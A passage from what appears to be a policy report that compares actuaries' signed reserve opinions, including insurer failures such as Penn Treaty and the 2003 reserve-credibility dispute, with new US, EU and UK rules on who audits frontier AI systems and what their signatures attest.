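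Penn Treaty had no parent company with the money to make up the difference. According to ThinkAdvisor (2017), it helped create the American market for long-term care insurance and had about 250,000 policies at its peak in 2000, but its premiums were too low and it struggled to raise them. The Pennsylvania Insurance Department blamed low investment returns across the industry and wrong assumptions about how many customers would drop their policies and how many would claim. A trade group's lawyer told The Wall Street Journal that Penn Treaty was what happens when the key assumptions all fail and regulators then refuse justified premium increases.

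The company sold policies from the 1980s until 2008. Pennsylvania placed it under state supervision in 2009 and asked a court to liquidate it that October, but the court did not order the liquidation until March 2017 (SHIP National Technical Assistance Center, *Brief Summary For Advocates*, 2017). By then, about 76,000 policyholders remained. State guarantee schemes took over the claims, but most cap payouts, and The Wall Street Journal estimated that about one policyholder in ten could lose some benefits.

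### Why the reserves were too low

An opinion can fail because the data were wrong, the assumptions had become outdated, managers pressured the actuary, nobody acted on a sound warning, or the danger lay outside the question the actuary had to answer. The table sorts the evidence by these causes.

| Cause | HIH | GE | Penn Treaty | US property and casualty insurers, 2001–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
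| Wrong data | Some concealment, but no wholesale fraud | Not established | Not established | Possible data problems at several small insurers that failed |
| Outdated assumptions | Secondary to poor pricing and management | Main cause | Main cause | Asbestos and other slow claims |
| Pressure from managers | Plausible: dominant chief executive, dependent actuary | Not established | Not established | Alleged by rating agencies and a regulator |
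| Warning ignored | Supported | Not established | Not established | Some actuaries warned; the response is unclear |
| Outside the question | No duty to hold a safety margin | Not established | Whether states would allow higher premiums | Rapid growth and too little reinsurance |

Outdated assumptions are the best-supported explanation, and an independent signer would not necessarily have noticed them. Most of the industry expected too many long-term care customers to let their policies lapse, so an outside actuary using the industry's usual figures would probably have made the same mistake. Asbestos was a similar case. The American Academy of Actuaries estimated that 30 to 35 per cent of the industry's reserve increases in 2002–2004 came from asbestos claims for accidents years or even decades earlier.

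Pressure from managers is harder to prove. Miller said that the shortage of risk warnings did little to rebut the accusation that actuaries were giving in to it. If the pressure came mainly through employment, outside consultants should have warned more often than employees. Among the thirty insurers with the largest shortfalls, consultants warned slightly less often, in three of nine opinions, compared with nine of 21 for company actuaries. These numbers are very small, and the companies with in-house signers were generally larger. Still, they don't support the idea that being paid a fee instead of a salary makes an actuary franker.

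Many of the small insurers that failed between 2005 and 2009 had grown too fast, charged too little or bought too little reinsurance. The Academy suggests in the actuaries' defence that some of these problems may have been outside the proper scope of an opinion on reserves. That is a fair defence of the individual signers, but it means a correct opinion on reserves could still give a policyholder the wrong idea about the company.

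### The credibility dispute of 2003

In November 2003, the rating agency Standard & Poor's published a report called *Insurance Actuaries—A Crisis of Credibility*. Its analyst Steve Dreyer said actuaries were "signing off on reserves that turn out to be wildly inaccurate", according to PropertyCasualty360's *Actuaries And Analysts Trade Barbs Over Reserve Deficiencies* (2003). Insurers had added $11.6 billion to their reserves in 2001 and $22 billion in 2002. Standard & Poor's excused the $10.9 billion of the 2002 figure that related to asbestos, but it was less forgiving about ordinary business such as car insurance and workers' compensation, and asked whether the cause was naivety or knavery. Dreyer also complained that some outside actuaries had contracts that barred clients from naming them.

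Fitch, another rating agency, estimated at about the same time that the industry's reserves were up to $77 billion too low. It blamed both "cheating" and "being wrong". Fitch used "cheating" to mean that managers deliberately chose reserves at the low end of the range to make profits look smoother.

The American Academy of Actuaries replied within two days that the Standard & Poor's report was "fundamentally flawed". The Academy's spokesman, Rade Musulin, said that actuaries had estimated reserves within reasonable ranges, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and exceptional volatility had pushed losses beyond what anyone could reasonably have expected. He argued that misfortune was not evidence of fraud. Dreyer then denied having accused actuaries of fraud and said that the real concern was the reliability of insurers' figures, whoever produced them. In May 2004, another Standard &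 Poor's analyst told Canadian Underwriter (2004) that simple uncertainty explained some of the errors but "deliberate earnings management" caused a good deal of them.

A reserve can involve cheating in Fitch's sense and still get a clean opinion. Chet Szczepanski, chief actuary at Pennsylvania's insurance department, saw no ethical problem in choosing the low end of a range if the actuary considers it adequate. In the worked example earlier, a reserve of 88 passed although the actuary's own estimate was 94.5. If a hundred insurers did the same, each would get a clean opinion, but together they would hold 650 less than their actuaries estimated they would need.

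Mary Frances Miller, president of the Casualty Actuarial Society (not the Ohio regulator), made this point to members in the society's *The Actuarial Review* (2004). Miller wrote that companies more often ask actuaries to approve reserves below their best estimate when business is bad, so estimates that are each reasonable add up to an unreasonable total. Miller also accepted Fitch's criticism that actuaries rely on insurers' past data and so do worst when the economy changes. The article was a much more substantial answer than the press release, which Miller admitted was harsher in tone than some of the profession's leaders would have liked.

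The Academy's board set up a wider inquiry in 2005, which produced the CRUSAP Task Force's *A Critical Review of the U.S. Actuarial Profession* (2006). The task force's seven members, all actuaries, held that the accuracy of an estimate is not a measure of an actuary's conduct, because the work is inherently uncertain. They thought the public often mistakes uncertainty for incompetence. But they also acknowledged that a client can threaten to find another actuary, and that this may affect the work. Regulators told the task force that they had seen poor work and were often reluctant to report it. The task force suggested that an insurer's insolvency might automatically trigger a review of the actuary's work.

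### How far the profession's defence holds

An estimate can be reasonable when the actuary makes it and still turn out wrong, so a single shortfall proves little about the person who signed. A large number of estimates is a better test. If insurers' errors were independent, those that held too much would largely offset those that held too little. Instead, the industry's reserves proved too low by $47 billion over three years, and too high by nearly $17 billion between 2006 and 2008. A common shock may have hit honest estimates, or actuaries may have shared outdated methods or accepted low reserves when profits were poor. The totals don't show which explanation is right, but they do rule out unrelated bad luck at individual companies.

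The profession can also point out that prevented failures, unlike actual ones, don't make the news. When an actuary persuades a company to hold more in reserve before signing, the only trace is a clean opinion. Such cases may account for some of the 99 per cent. Bob Anker, a retired actuary and former chief executive, described an executive who overstated reserves in good years to cut taxes. Anker told the executive that this could lead to prison, and the executive stopped. Readers of the company's opinions would not have known about the conversation.

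There's no good count of such cases. Chuck Bryan, a consultant, pointed out in 2004 that nobody had proved insolvencies to be less common since opinions became compulsory. The early finding that 81 of 105 failed insurers had no opinion would favour opinions only if a higher proportion of surviving insurers had one. Regulators were also changing other rules when opinions became compulsory, so even a clear fall in insolvencies would be hard to credit to opinions.

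### The delay between signature and outcome

Miller of the Ohio department noticed that actuaries got reserves for personal insurance, such as home and car cover, "pretty close". In commercial insurance, traditional methods sometimes produced estimates that were "way off", and nobody discovered this until much of the damage was done. The signers belonged to the same profession and worked under the same rules, but commercial claims are harder to predict. They also take longer to settle, so an actuary can apply a bad assumption to several more years of business before payments show it was wrong.

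By the time an error in signed reserves is obvious, the signer may have moved on, and managers can blame the loss on something that happened since. The CRUSAP Task Force warned that poor actuarial work can go unnoticed for a long time where oversight is lax, particularly because many people who use the work can't judge its quality. After the 2003 dispute, the Casualty Actuarial Society's board considered a public track record of signers. Such a record could be useful within a few years for car insurance, but it could take much longer for long-term care, where the policies GE reviewed in 2017 were up to 28 years old.

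Delay can also save a company. Of the thirty insurers with the largest shortfalls in 2002, 80 per cent were still selling insurance in 2010 without financial difficulty. Because their claims took years to fall due, they had time to raise prices and find new capital. Some of the nine that were insolvent in hindsight might have closed if their actuaries had estimated the claims correctly in 2001.

Some claims about AI safety get much faster feedback than opinions on reserves. Government testers check some of them before release, and once a system is public, users can test a claim that its safeguards will stop them from getting certain answers. A signer who made many such claims could build up a track record within months. But developers update their systems so often that some of the feedback would be about a version that no longer exists.

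Feedback on a claim about catastrophe could be slower than in long-term care insurance, or never come. Suppose that a hundred systems run for ten years each, all with a safety case like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched, and that the true risk for each is one in ten thousand a year instead of one in ten million. There is still a 90 per cent chance that no catastrophe occurs, in which case a regulator could not distinguish these signers' records from those of signers who had been right. The first sign of the error might be the catastrophe itself, whereas GE discovered its error from a rise in claims and had seven years to pay for it.

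## What current AI laws ask an auditor to sign

In 2026, American states began to pass laws on AI auditors. Illinois will require outside audits of the largest developers from 2028, and California will bar unregistered auditors from some of this work from 2029. Neither state requires an opinion on whether a system is safe. Illinois comes closest to the actuarial model because a named person must sign, but that person mainly certifies that the developer has followed the law and its own published rules.

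### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws on frontier AI, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

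The audit requirement applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, such a company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model.

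Once a year, the company must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with these requirements. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets the definition if that is later. The auditor's report must describe:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", and any material deviations
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
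- the people who carried out the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the method of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed

The report must also carry "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results of the audit". Illinois law now requires such signatures, which Brundage and colleagues had mentioned only in a footnote. The developer has 30 days to publish the report and a summary. It may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety, but a signer's name would rarely qualify, so the public should normally be able to learn who signed.

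#### What the Illinois signature covers

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to withholding any model that helps a novice complete more than 40 per cent of the steps in making a dangerous pathogen. The developer tests a new model, gets 31 per cent, and releases it. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test, recorded the result correctly and had the right executive approve the release. The auditor can then sign a finding of substantial compliance without deciding whether 40 per cent was a sensible limit. The Act requires developers to describe how they set such thresholds but sets no minimum standard for them. An actuary in the same position would certify that an insurer had followed its own reserving manual, not that the reserves were reasonable.

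One provision could bring the auditor much closer to giving an opinion on safety. The same section of the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit covers compliance with the whole section. If the developer in the example also published a claim that its model posed no material risk of catastrophe, the auditor would have to consider whether that claim was misleading. But a false statement does not break the rule if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had complied even though its system was dangerous, much as an actuary can properly call a reserve reasonable before it proves too low.

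"Substantially" also leaves much to the auditor's judgment. An American actuary must state a materiality standard in dollars and explain it. The Illinois auditor must describe material deviations and the method of the audit, but the Act does not specifically require a materiality threshold. Two auditors could find the same missed test and disagree about whether to mention it, and readers might not learn why.

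The Illinois audit also differs from a safety case in timing, because it is annual and not tied to a release. A company could release a model in February and have no audit until December, when it may have already replaced the model. The summary a company publishes when it releases a model must describe how far outside evaluators took part, but the Act does not require them to approve anything.

#### Competence and enforcement in Illinois

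The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. This requirement applies to the third party, which will usually be a firm. The Act sets no examination or qualification for the lead auditor, and does not specify who decides whether a firm is competent enough. In practice, the developer will decide first, when it hires the firm.

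The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards are well developed for company accounts and internal controls, but Brundage and colleagues found that AI safety has no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough. An auditor will therefore be better able to check who approved a release than whether the approval was wise.

The access rules are stronger than those in most voluntary arrangements. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may limit note-taking. It has to send the state only the redacted report, whereas an American insurance regulator can ask for the actuary's full confidential report.

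The Illinois attorney general can sue a large developer that skips the audit, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The law sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report and gives no agency the power to remove an auditor, though duties under other laws still apply.

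A developer may eventually be able to avoid the Illinois audit by complying with federal rules. The state can designate federal rules as a substitute if they are at least substantially equivalent to its own and require independent audits of how the developer assesses catastrophic risk. Such an audit could be more demanding than a check on compliance, depending on how the federal rules defined it.

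### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors without requiring audits. It became law in September 2026 and is stricter than earlier versions, which would have had auditors enrol with the state. By 1 January 2029, the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of AI auditors, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without being on it.

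An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows its published safety framework seems to qualify, because California law requires large developers to have one and comply with it. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon might not qualify if the tester didn't refer to any legal requirement.

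Registration under AB 1405 is in substance a licence, because unregistered auditors may not do the work and the state can withdraw registration. But applicants do not have to pass an exam. They supply a business name, contact details, the laws they audit against, any certifications they hold, a description of their services in up to 500 words, and a written procedure that refers to the standards they use. An applicant with no certifications can say so and still register. The agency must also publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

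Once work begins, the law requires the people on an audit to "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, including specialist expertise. That makes sense for frontier AI, where nobody is expert in everything, but it allows someone who doesn't understand the model to sign. The agency can adopt further professional standards, including for competence, so it could add a stricter test later without a new statute.

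The auditor's report must cover the scope, results and limitations of the audit, including any important gaps in access or evidence. It must also state whether the company has followed its own safety standards, to the extent that the audit covers them. The auditor signs a separate statement that they conducted the audit as the law requires, and so does not directly vouch for the findings, let alone the safety of the system.

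An "AI auditor" can be a person, a partnership or a corporation, so a firm can sign in its own name. An earlier draft would have required a signed statement from "each auditor", but only to certify that the audit was complete. The legislature also narrowed the draft's ban on auditors taking jobs with companies they had audited.

If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. If the registered auditor is a firm, removal does not stop the person who led the bad audit from joining another firm. The process depends heavily on complaints, since the law provides for the agency to investigate when it receives a report of a violation. The firm's own staff may be the most likely to notice a violation, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report it.

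California has a separate rule for licensed accountants and accounting firms. They count as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow the accounting profession's own standards and cover the required subjects. Complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy, which already licenses and disciplines them. An accountancy licence is the only individual professional licence in any of the new state laws. The profession's standards require competence and due care in general terms, but an accountant can qualify without ever having tested an AI model.

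### Licences for organisations

The governor signed SB 813 on the same day as AB 1405, CIO Dive reported. The law creates a higher status, the "independent verification organisation", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for this status and procedures for suspending or ending it. The agency must consider grounds for doing so that include misrepresentation in an audit report, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

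SB 813 fits a safety opinion better than AB 1405 does, because the expertise involved concerns risk and not only compliance. But it does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations, or anyone to sign a conclusion. Each organisation must report annually to the state on its methods, funding and governance, but need not report its findings about any particular model. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the arrangement a voluntary framework.

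An earlier version went much further. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private organisations would have certified the safety of AI models and applications, and withdrawn certification from any that stopped meeting their requirements. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits. This is the clearest case of an American state considering a formal attestation of safety, and the legislature dropped it. Even that version would not have made a licensed individual responsible for the judgement.

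Virginia scaled back its bill in a similar way. According to VPAP (2026), a non-partisan group that tracks Virginia politics, HB 797 as introduced would have let verification organisations apply to a state agency for a licence. The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) instead directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for these organisations is feasible, and to consider licensing only if it recommends such a framework. The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026. The commission was also asked to study whether there are measurable ways to determine levels of AI risk. A legislature would need to answer that question before it could test anyone's skill in measuring that risk.

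A June 2026 discussion draft in Congress also proposed an operating licence for verification organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act took a similar approach in July.

### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists "police yourselves" among the accord's terms. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

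The accord has moved faster than any of the statutes. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a full year before the Illinois requirement begins. The companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews, so they are due to choose their auditors before they settle the standards for the controls those auditors will examine.

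Under the accord, the outside assessors judge whether a company's safeguards work, which is more useful than checking whether the company followed its own procedures. But Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to make this assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore honour the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the gap is real. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safeguards, or agree a scope that leaves out the worst risks, and still say it had met the commitment.

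The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks, meaning harm on a very large scale, must run their own tests and also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the models. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned and experience of testing models, but they don't need a licence.

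A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also do so if it searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception is a practical response to a shortage of evaluators, but an insurer that could not find an actuary would not normally be free to assess its reserves alone. Even when outside evaluators take part, they supply test results, and the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

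Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in November 2026 that would include outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. These evaluators would have better access than an annual visit allows, because they could see how a developer reaches its decisions and follow a model as it changes. But making them answerable for a conclusion would take a separate rule about who signs and what the signature means.

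### New York City's experience with compulsory audits

New York City already requires AI audits in a much narrower field. Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers have needed an independent bias audit of such a tool within the year before using it, and have had to publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines start at $500 and rise to as much as $1,500 for later violations.

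The audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool selects 40 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants, the auditor divides 30 by 40 and reports an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups. The law sets no passing score and doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the tool is fair, hold a licence or credential, or sign the audit.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without an audit report did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others could decide that their tools fell outside the definition because a human still had enough influence over the decision. An outsider could not distinguish these employers from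 those that ignored the law, which is the problem the paper's title refers to.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues were similarly critical in *Auditing Work* (2024), after interviewing 16 experts and practitioners. They found that the law left unclear which tools it covered and who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers worked out the answers themselves.

Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department in charge had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

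Illinois has avoided part of this problem. From 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. From 2028, anyone will be able to compare that list with the audit reports on the companies' websites. Only a handful of companies will need checking, and most of them are famous. California's register looks more vulnerable, because it relies on complaints about auditors and few people outside an audit will know enough to complain.

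The New York figures are weaker evidence about whether audits work when companies carry them out. A bias audit produces a ratio that another person can recalculate from the same data, whereas a safety audit depends far more on judgement. Poor compliance with the simpler requirement is therefore a warning about enforcement, but it is little evidence of how good signed opinions on frontier systems would be.

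### Does any regime require a licensed opinion on safety?

None of these regimes requires a licensed individual to give an opinion on whether an AI system is safe. Illinois requires an individual to sign, but that person doesn't need a licence. California requires something close to a licence, but a firm can hold it, and the signature covers how the audit was conducted. The White House accord and the EU code come closer to addressing whether the system is safe, but they largely let the developer choose the assessor. The table compares these regimes with Canada's appointed actuary.

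| Regime | Who signs | What the auditor attests or reports | Competence required | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's appointed actuary | A named individual | Whether reserves are adequate | Fellowship of the actuarial institute | The insurance supervisor |
| Illinois SB 315 | The lead auditor, by name | Substantial compliance with the law, including the developer's own framework | "Demonstrated competence" of the third party; no set test | Nobody under the Act |
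| California AB 1405 | The registered auditor, a person or firm | That the audit followed the law; findings on compliance go in the report | Collective skills of the audit team; no entrance test | The state agency; the accountancy board disciplines accountants |
| California SB 813 | No signature required | No audit required | Expertise in assessing AI risk, under criteria due by 2028 | The state agency can end the special status |
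| Virginia HB 797 | Study only | Study only | Study only | Study only |
| White House accord | Not defined | Whether safeguards work | Not defined | Nobody by law |
| EU code of practice | No signature required | Results of tests for systemic risk | Expertise in the risk and in testing models | No removal procedure |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No signature required | Differences in selection rates between groups | None set | No removal procedure |

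## Deciding who may sign

Illinois asks for "demonstrated competence" and California for a team with the right collective skills, but neither state requires the signer to pass an examination. American insurance regulators set far more specific requirements for actuaries.

### How an actuary qualifies

No American state issues a general licence to practise as an actuary. Private societies set the examinations, and the NAIC specifies in its instructions which of their credentials qualify someone to sign. Until 2019, any member in good standing of the Casualty Actuarial Society could sign opinions for property and casualty insurers, and so could a member of the American Academy of Actuaries whom one of the Academy's committees had approved for this work.

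The NAIC rewrote the definition for the 2019 accounts, after comparing what the societies taught with what the job required. A "qualified actuary" must now:

- hold an accepted credential and have passed the particular exams that deal with reserves and American regulation
- meet the profession's US standards on education, experience and continuing education
- belong to a professional body that enforces the actuarial code of conduct and takes part in the profession's disciplinary system

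The NAIC's new definition of who may sign put less weight on which society an actuary belonged to and more on what the actuary had studied. A Fellow of the Casualty Actuarial Society, for example, must have passed its exam on American regulation and financial reporting. An Associate, who has passed fewer exams, must also have passed the advanced exam on estimating what insurers owe. The definition also let in some Fellows of the Society of Actuaries, which is known mainly for life insurance and pensions, if they had specialised in general insurance and taken the American exams. The Academy's committee can still approve someone without the usual exams for particular kinds of business.

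Besides passing exams, the actuary needs at least three years of responsible experience relevant to this kind of opinion, under the review of someone who was qualified to sign it at the time. They must also complete 30 hours of continuing education each year, at least 15 directly relevant to the opinion. An actuary who has passed every exam and spent ten years pricing car insurance may therefore still be ineligible.

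Actuaries initially decide for themselves whether their experience is relevant enough. But since 2019, they have had to explain to the insurer's board each year how they meet the definition, and the board must record that it reviewed the explanation.

### What such a credential depends on

The NAIC could write a short rule because the profession already had most of what the rule refers to:

- an agreed body of knowledge, so that examiners know what to ask
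- standards of practice, so that candidates can learn what competent work looks like
- a gatekeeping body that can admit people and turn them away
- legal recognition, so that some work is open only to people with the credential
- enough candidates to support the exams and give clients a choice

Actuaries acquired these over time. The Casualty Actuarial Society had been examining people for decades when the NAIC introduced reserve opinions in the mid-1970s, but the Actuarial Standards Board dates only from 1988. The rules on who could sign were also loose at first, and people who weren't actuaries signed many of the early opinions on insurers that later failed.

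### The software engineering examination

American engineers tried to create a similar credential for software. A professional engineer, or PE, holds a state licence to offer engineering services to the public. Applicants usually need an accredited four-year degree, a pass in an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, four years of acceptable experience, a pass in a second exam on professional practice, and recommendations from licensed engineers.

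Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998, and it accepted experience alone until 2006. After that, candidates had to take an exam in another branch of engineering because none existed yet for software, according to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). NSPE joined the Texas licensing board and two organisations of electrical and computer engineers to develop a software exam. They argued that licensing software engineers mattered for public health and safety.

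The software engineering licensing exam was first given in 2013. Only 81 people took it over five sittings, according to NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams for the state boards. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row. Its board decided in February 2018 to end the software engineering exam, and the last sitting was in April 2019.

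Tim Miller, NCEES's director of exam services, told NSPE that few software graduates were even taking the fundamentals exam, which comes first. He added that if state boards weren't regulating the profession, "it's tough to get people to take the exam". The exam had a respected examiner and the support of professional societies, but software engineers could do almost any job without it.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society of computer scientists, had opposed licensing software engineers since 1999. It then set up a task force on safety-critical software, which unanimously opposed licensing too. The task force's chairs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, explained why in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). The fundamentals exam tested subjects such as chemistry and thermodynamics, which left candidates little time to study computing. Updating a licensing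 exam typically took three years. Examiners had switched to multiple-choice questions after legal challenges to subjective marking, and the task force doubted that these could test skill with safety-critical software.

The task force thought even a practical licensing scheme would have done little for safety. No agreed, comprehensive body of knowledge existed, and the committee trying to write one had left out the special demands of safety-critical systems. An exam that tested only for minimum competence would not improve the software much. Nearly all states also exempted engineers employed by companies, who wrote most of the software in question.

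Some of these objections don't apply to AI safety cases. Knight and Leveson asked where licensing would stop among designers, coders, testers and managers, but only the signer of a safety case would need a licence. They pointed out that states already approve road and building designs this way. Many people may work on a design, but only the person who authorises it for submission has to be licensed. A law requiring a signed opinion could also cover company employees, and it would create the demand that the software exam lacked. In 2001, about 40 per cent of civil engineers were licensed but only 10 per cent of electrical engineers, probably because civil engineers more often sign documents that the state requires.

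The other objections are harder to answer. An exam that takes three years to update couldn't keep up with frontier AI, and a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of whether someone can find the flaw in an argument. A statute that creates demand for a credential also can't create the knowledge that the credential is supposed to prove.

### What AI auditors agree on

In July 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which both study technology policy, published *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025). It reports on interviews with 15 people who audit AI systems, test models, write standards or train auditors. The interviewees broadly agreed that an auditor needs technical knowledge, a grasp of law and policy, and an understanding of how companies manage risk.

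The interviewees disagreed about how to apply these. When asked what the work consists of, they named a wide range of methods and disciplines. Several people with experience in fields such as finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for an examination with defined standards and consequences, while others found the term useful with clients. One interviewee thought the methods for evaluating increasingly autonomous AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is even roughly right, someone who qualified by testing chatbots would have to learn mostly new methods to evaluate agents.

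Nearly all the interviewees favoured some kind of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed on who should run it, and many suggested their own organisation. Some also doubted that a certificate would mean much. Clients cannot easily tell how demanding a certificate is, and experienced auditors already find work without one. If only newcomers get certified, clients may start to see the certificate as a sign of inexperience. People with a general certificate may also trust their own judgement in a field they don't know, such as medicine or finance, and pass a system that is unsafe there.

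Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common any of these views is, and some interviewees had a stake in selling certification. That stake makes their doubts more convincing, but it also explains why agreement on a gatekeeper may be slow. Groves and colleagues recommend certificates in separate tracks, so that people can prove the expertise they actually have.

### Britain's plan for a profession

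Britain has gone further than the American states in working out how such a profession could begin. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) compares three ways to improve the quality of outside auditors: certifying people, certifying processes and accrediting firms.

A process certificate would show, for instance, that an auditor's test for bias follows a published standard. The government thought it was too early for such certificates. Good practice was still emerging, so a certificate might suggest a consensus that did not exist, and auditors might find it harder to change a certified method when a better one appeared. Certification can also be slow and expensive. A 2021 survey on a scheme for cybersecurity products found that approval took six months to a year on average, and that the cost kept many firms away.

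Under accreditation, UKAS, the national accreditation body, would check whether a firm is competent. It would need standards to check firms against, and few existed. The government also expected common requirements to be hard to write because auditors offered such different services.

The UK government therefore prioritised certifying people, partly because the alternatives were less ready. It expected qualified staff to help good firms stand out, and the UK Cyber Security Council had already built a similar scheme for another young profession. Certifying people also requires agreed standards, but the work can proceed in stages, since auditors can agree on a code of ethics before they agree on how to test a model. The government accepted that creating a regulated body straight away might be premature, so it planned to begin with a voluntary code and a skills framework and move on to certification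 or registration later, perhaps for auditors first.

Research for the roadmap also found little formal training. Firms mostly taught auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive and rarely useful in practice. Certificates in AI assurance existed, but the government found their quality hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them.

A consortium to do this work began in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, with an initial term of one year. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the other founding members. In that year the consortium is supposed to deliver a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registration, and a statement of the information auditors need from clients, according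 to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. It is also due to make recommendations on data standards and on how the profession should grow.

At the launch, the trade association techUK said in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that the field still had no agreed competency framework or professional body. Little seems to have changed by the autumn, when the consortium had apparently not yet published a code, a framework or a register. In a speech on 24 September, BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, described the consortium as helping to build "some of the foundations for this emerging profession" (O'Sullivan, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, 2026).

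Logan also said that four in five BCS members wanted some form of recognised ethical training or certification. That is encouraging, but people who support certification in a survey may not go on to study for it, as the promoters of the software exam discovered.

The consortium covers all kinds of AI, and none of its founding members specializes in evaluating frontier AI, as METR and Apollo Research do. An auditor on its future register might be very good at checking a hospital's diagnostic software but know little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

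### The credentials that already exist

Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme designed for frontier AI. To be accredited, everyone would first have to show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then earn endorsements in specialities such as alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intended), biosecurity or information security. Firms could be accredited based on their qualified staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still gain experience through limited work such as technical analysis. The scheme, which nobody has built yet, resembles the modular certificate that Groves and colleagues favour.

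The credentials available in 2026 are more general. The best known for individuals come from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and ISACA, an association of information systems auditors. BABL AI, an auditing company, and ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation, also train and certify auditors. For organisations, the international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how a company manages its AI.

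| Credential | Who can hold it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP's AI Governance Professional | An individual | Knowledge of AI law, risk and governance, in a multiple-choice exam |
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | An individual with a recognised audit credential | AI governance, the running of AI systems and audit techniques, in a multiple-choice exam |
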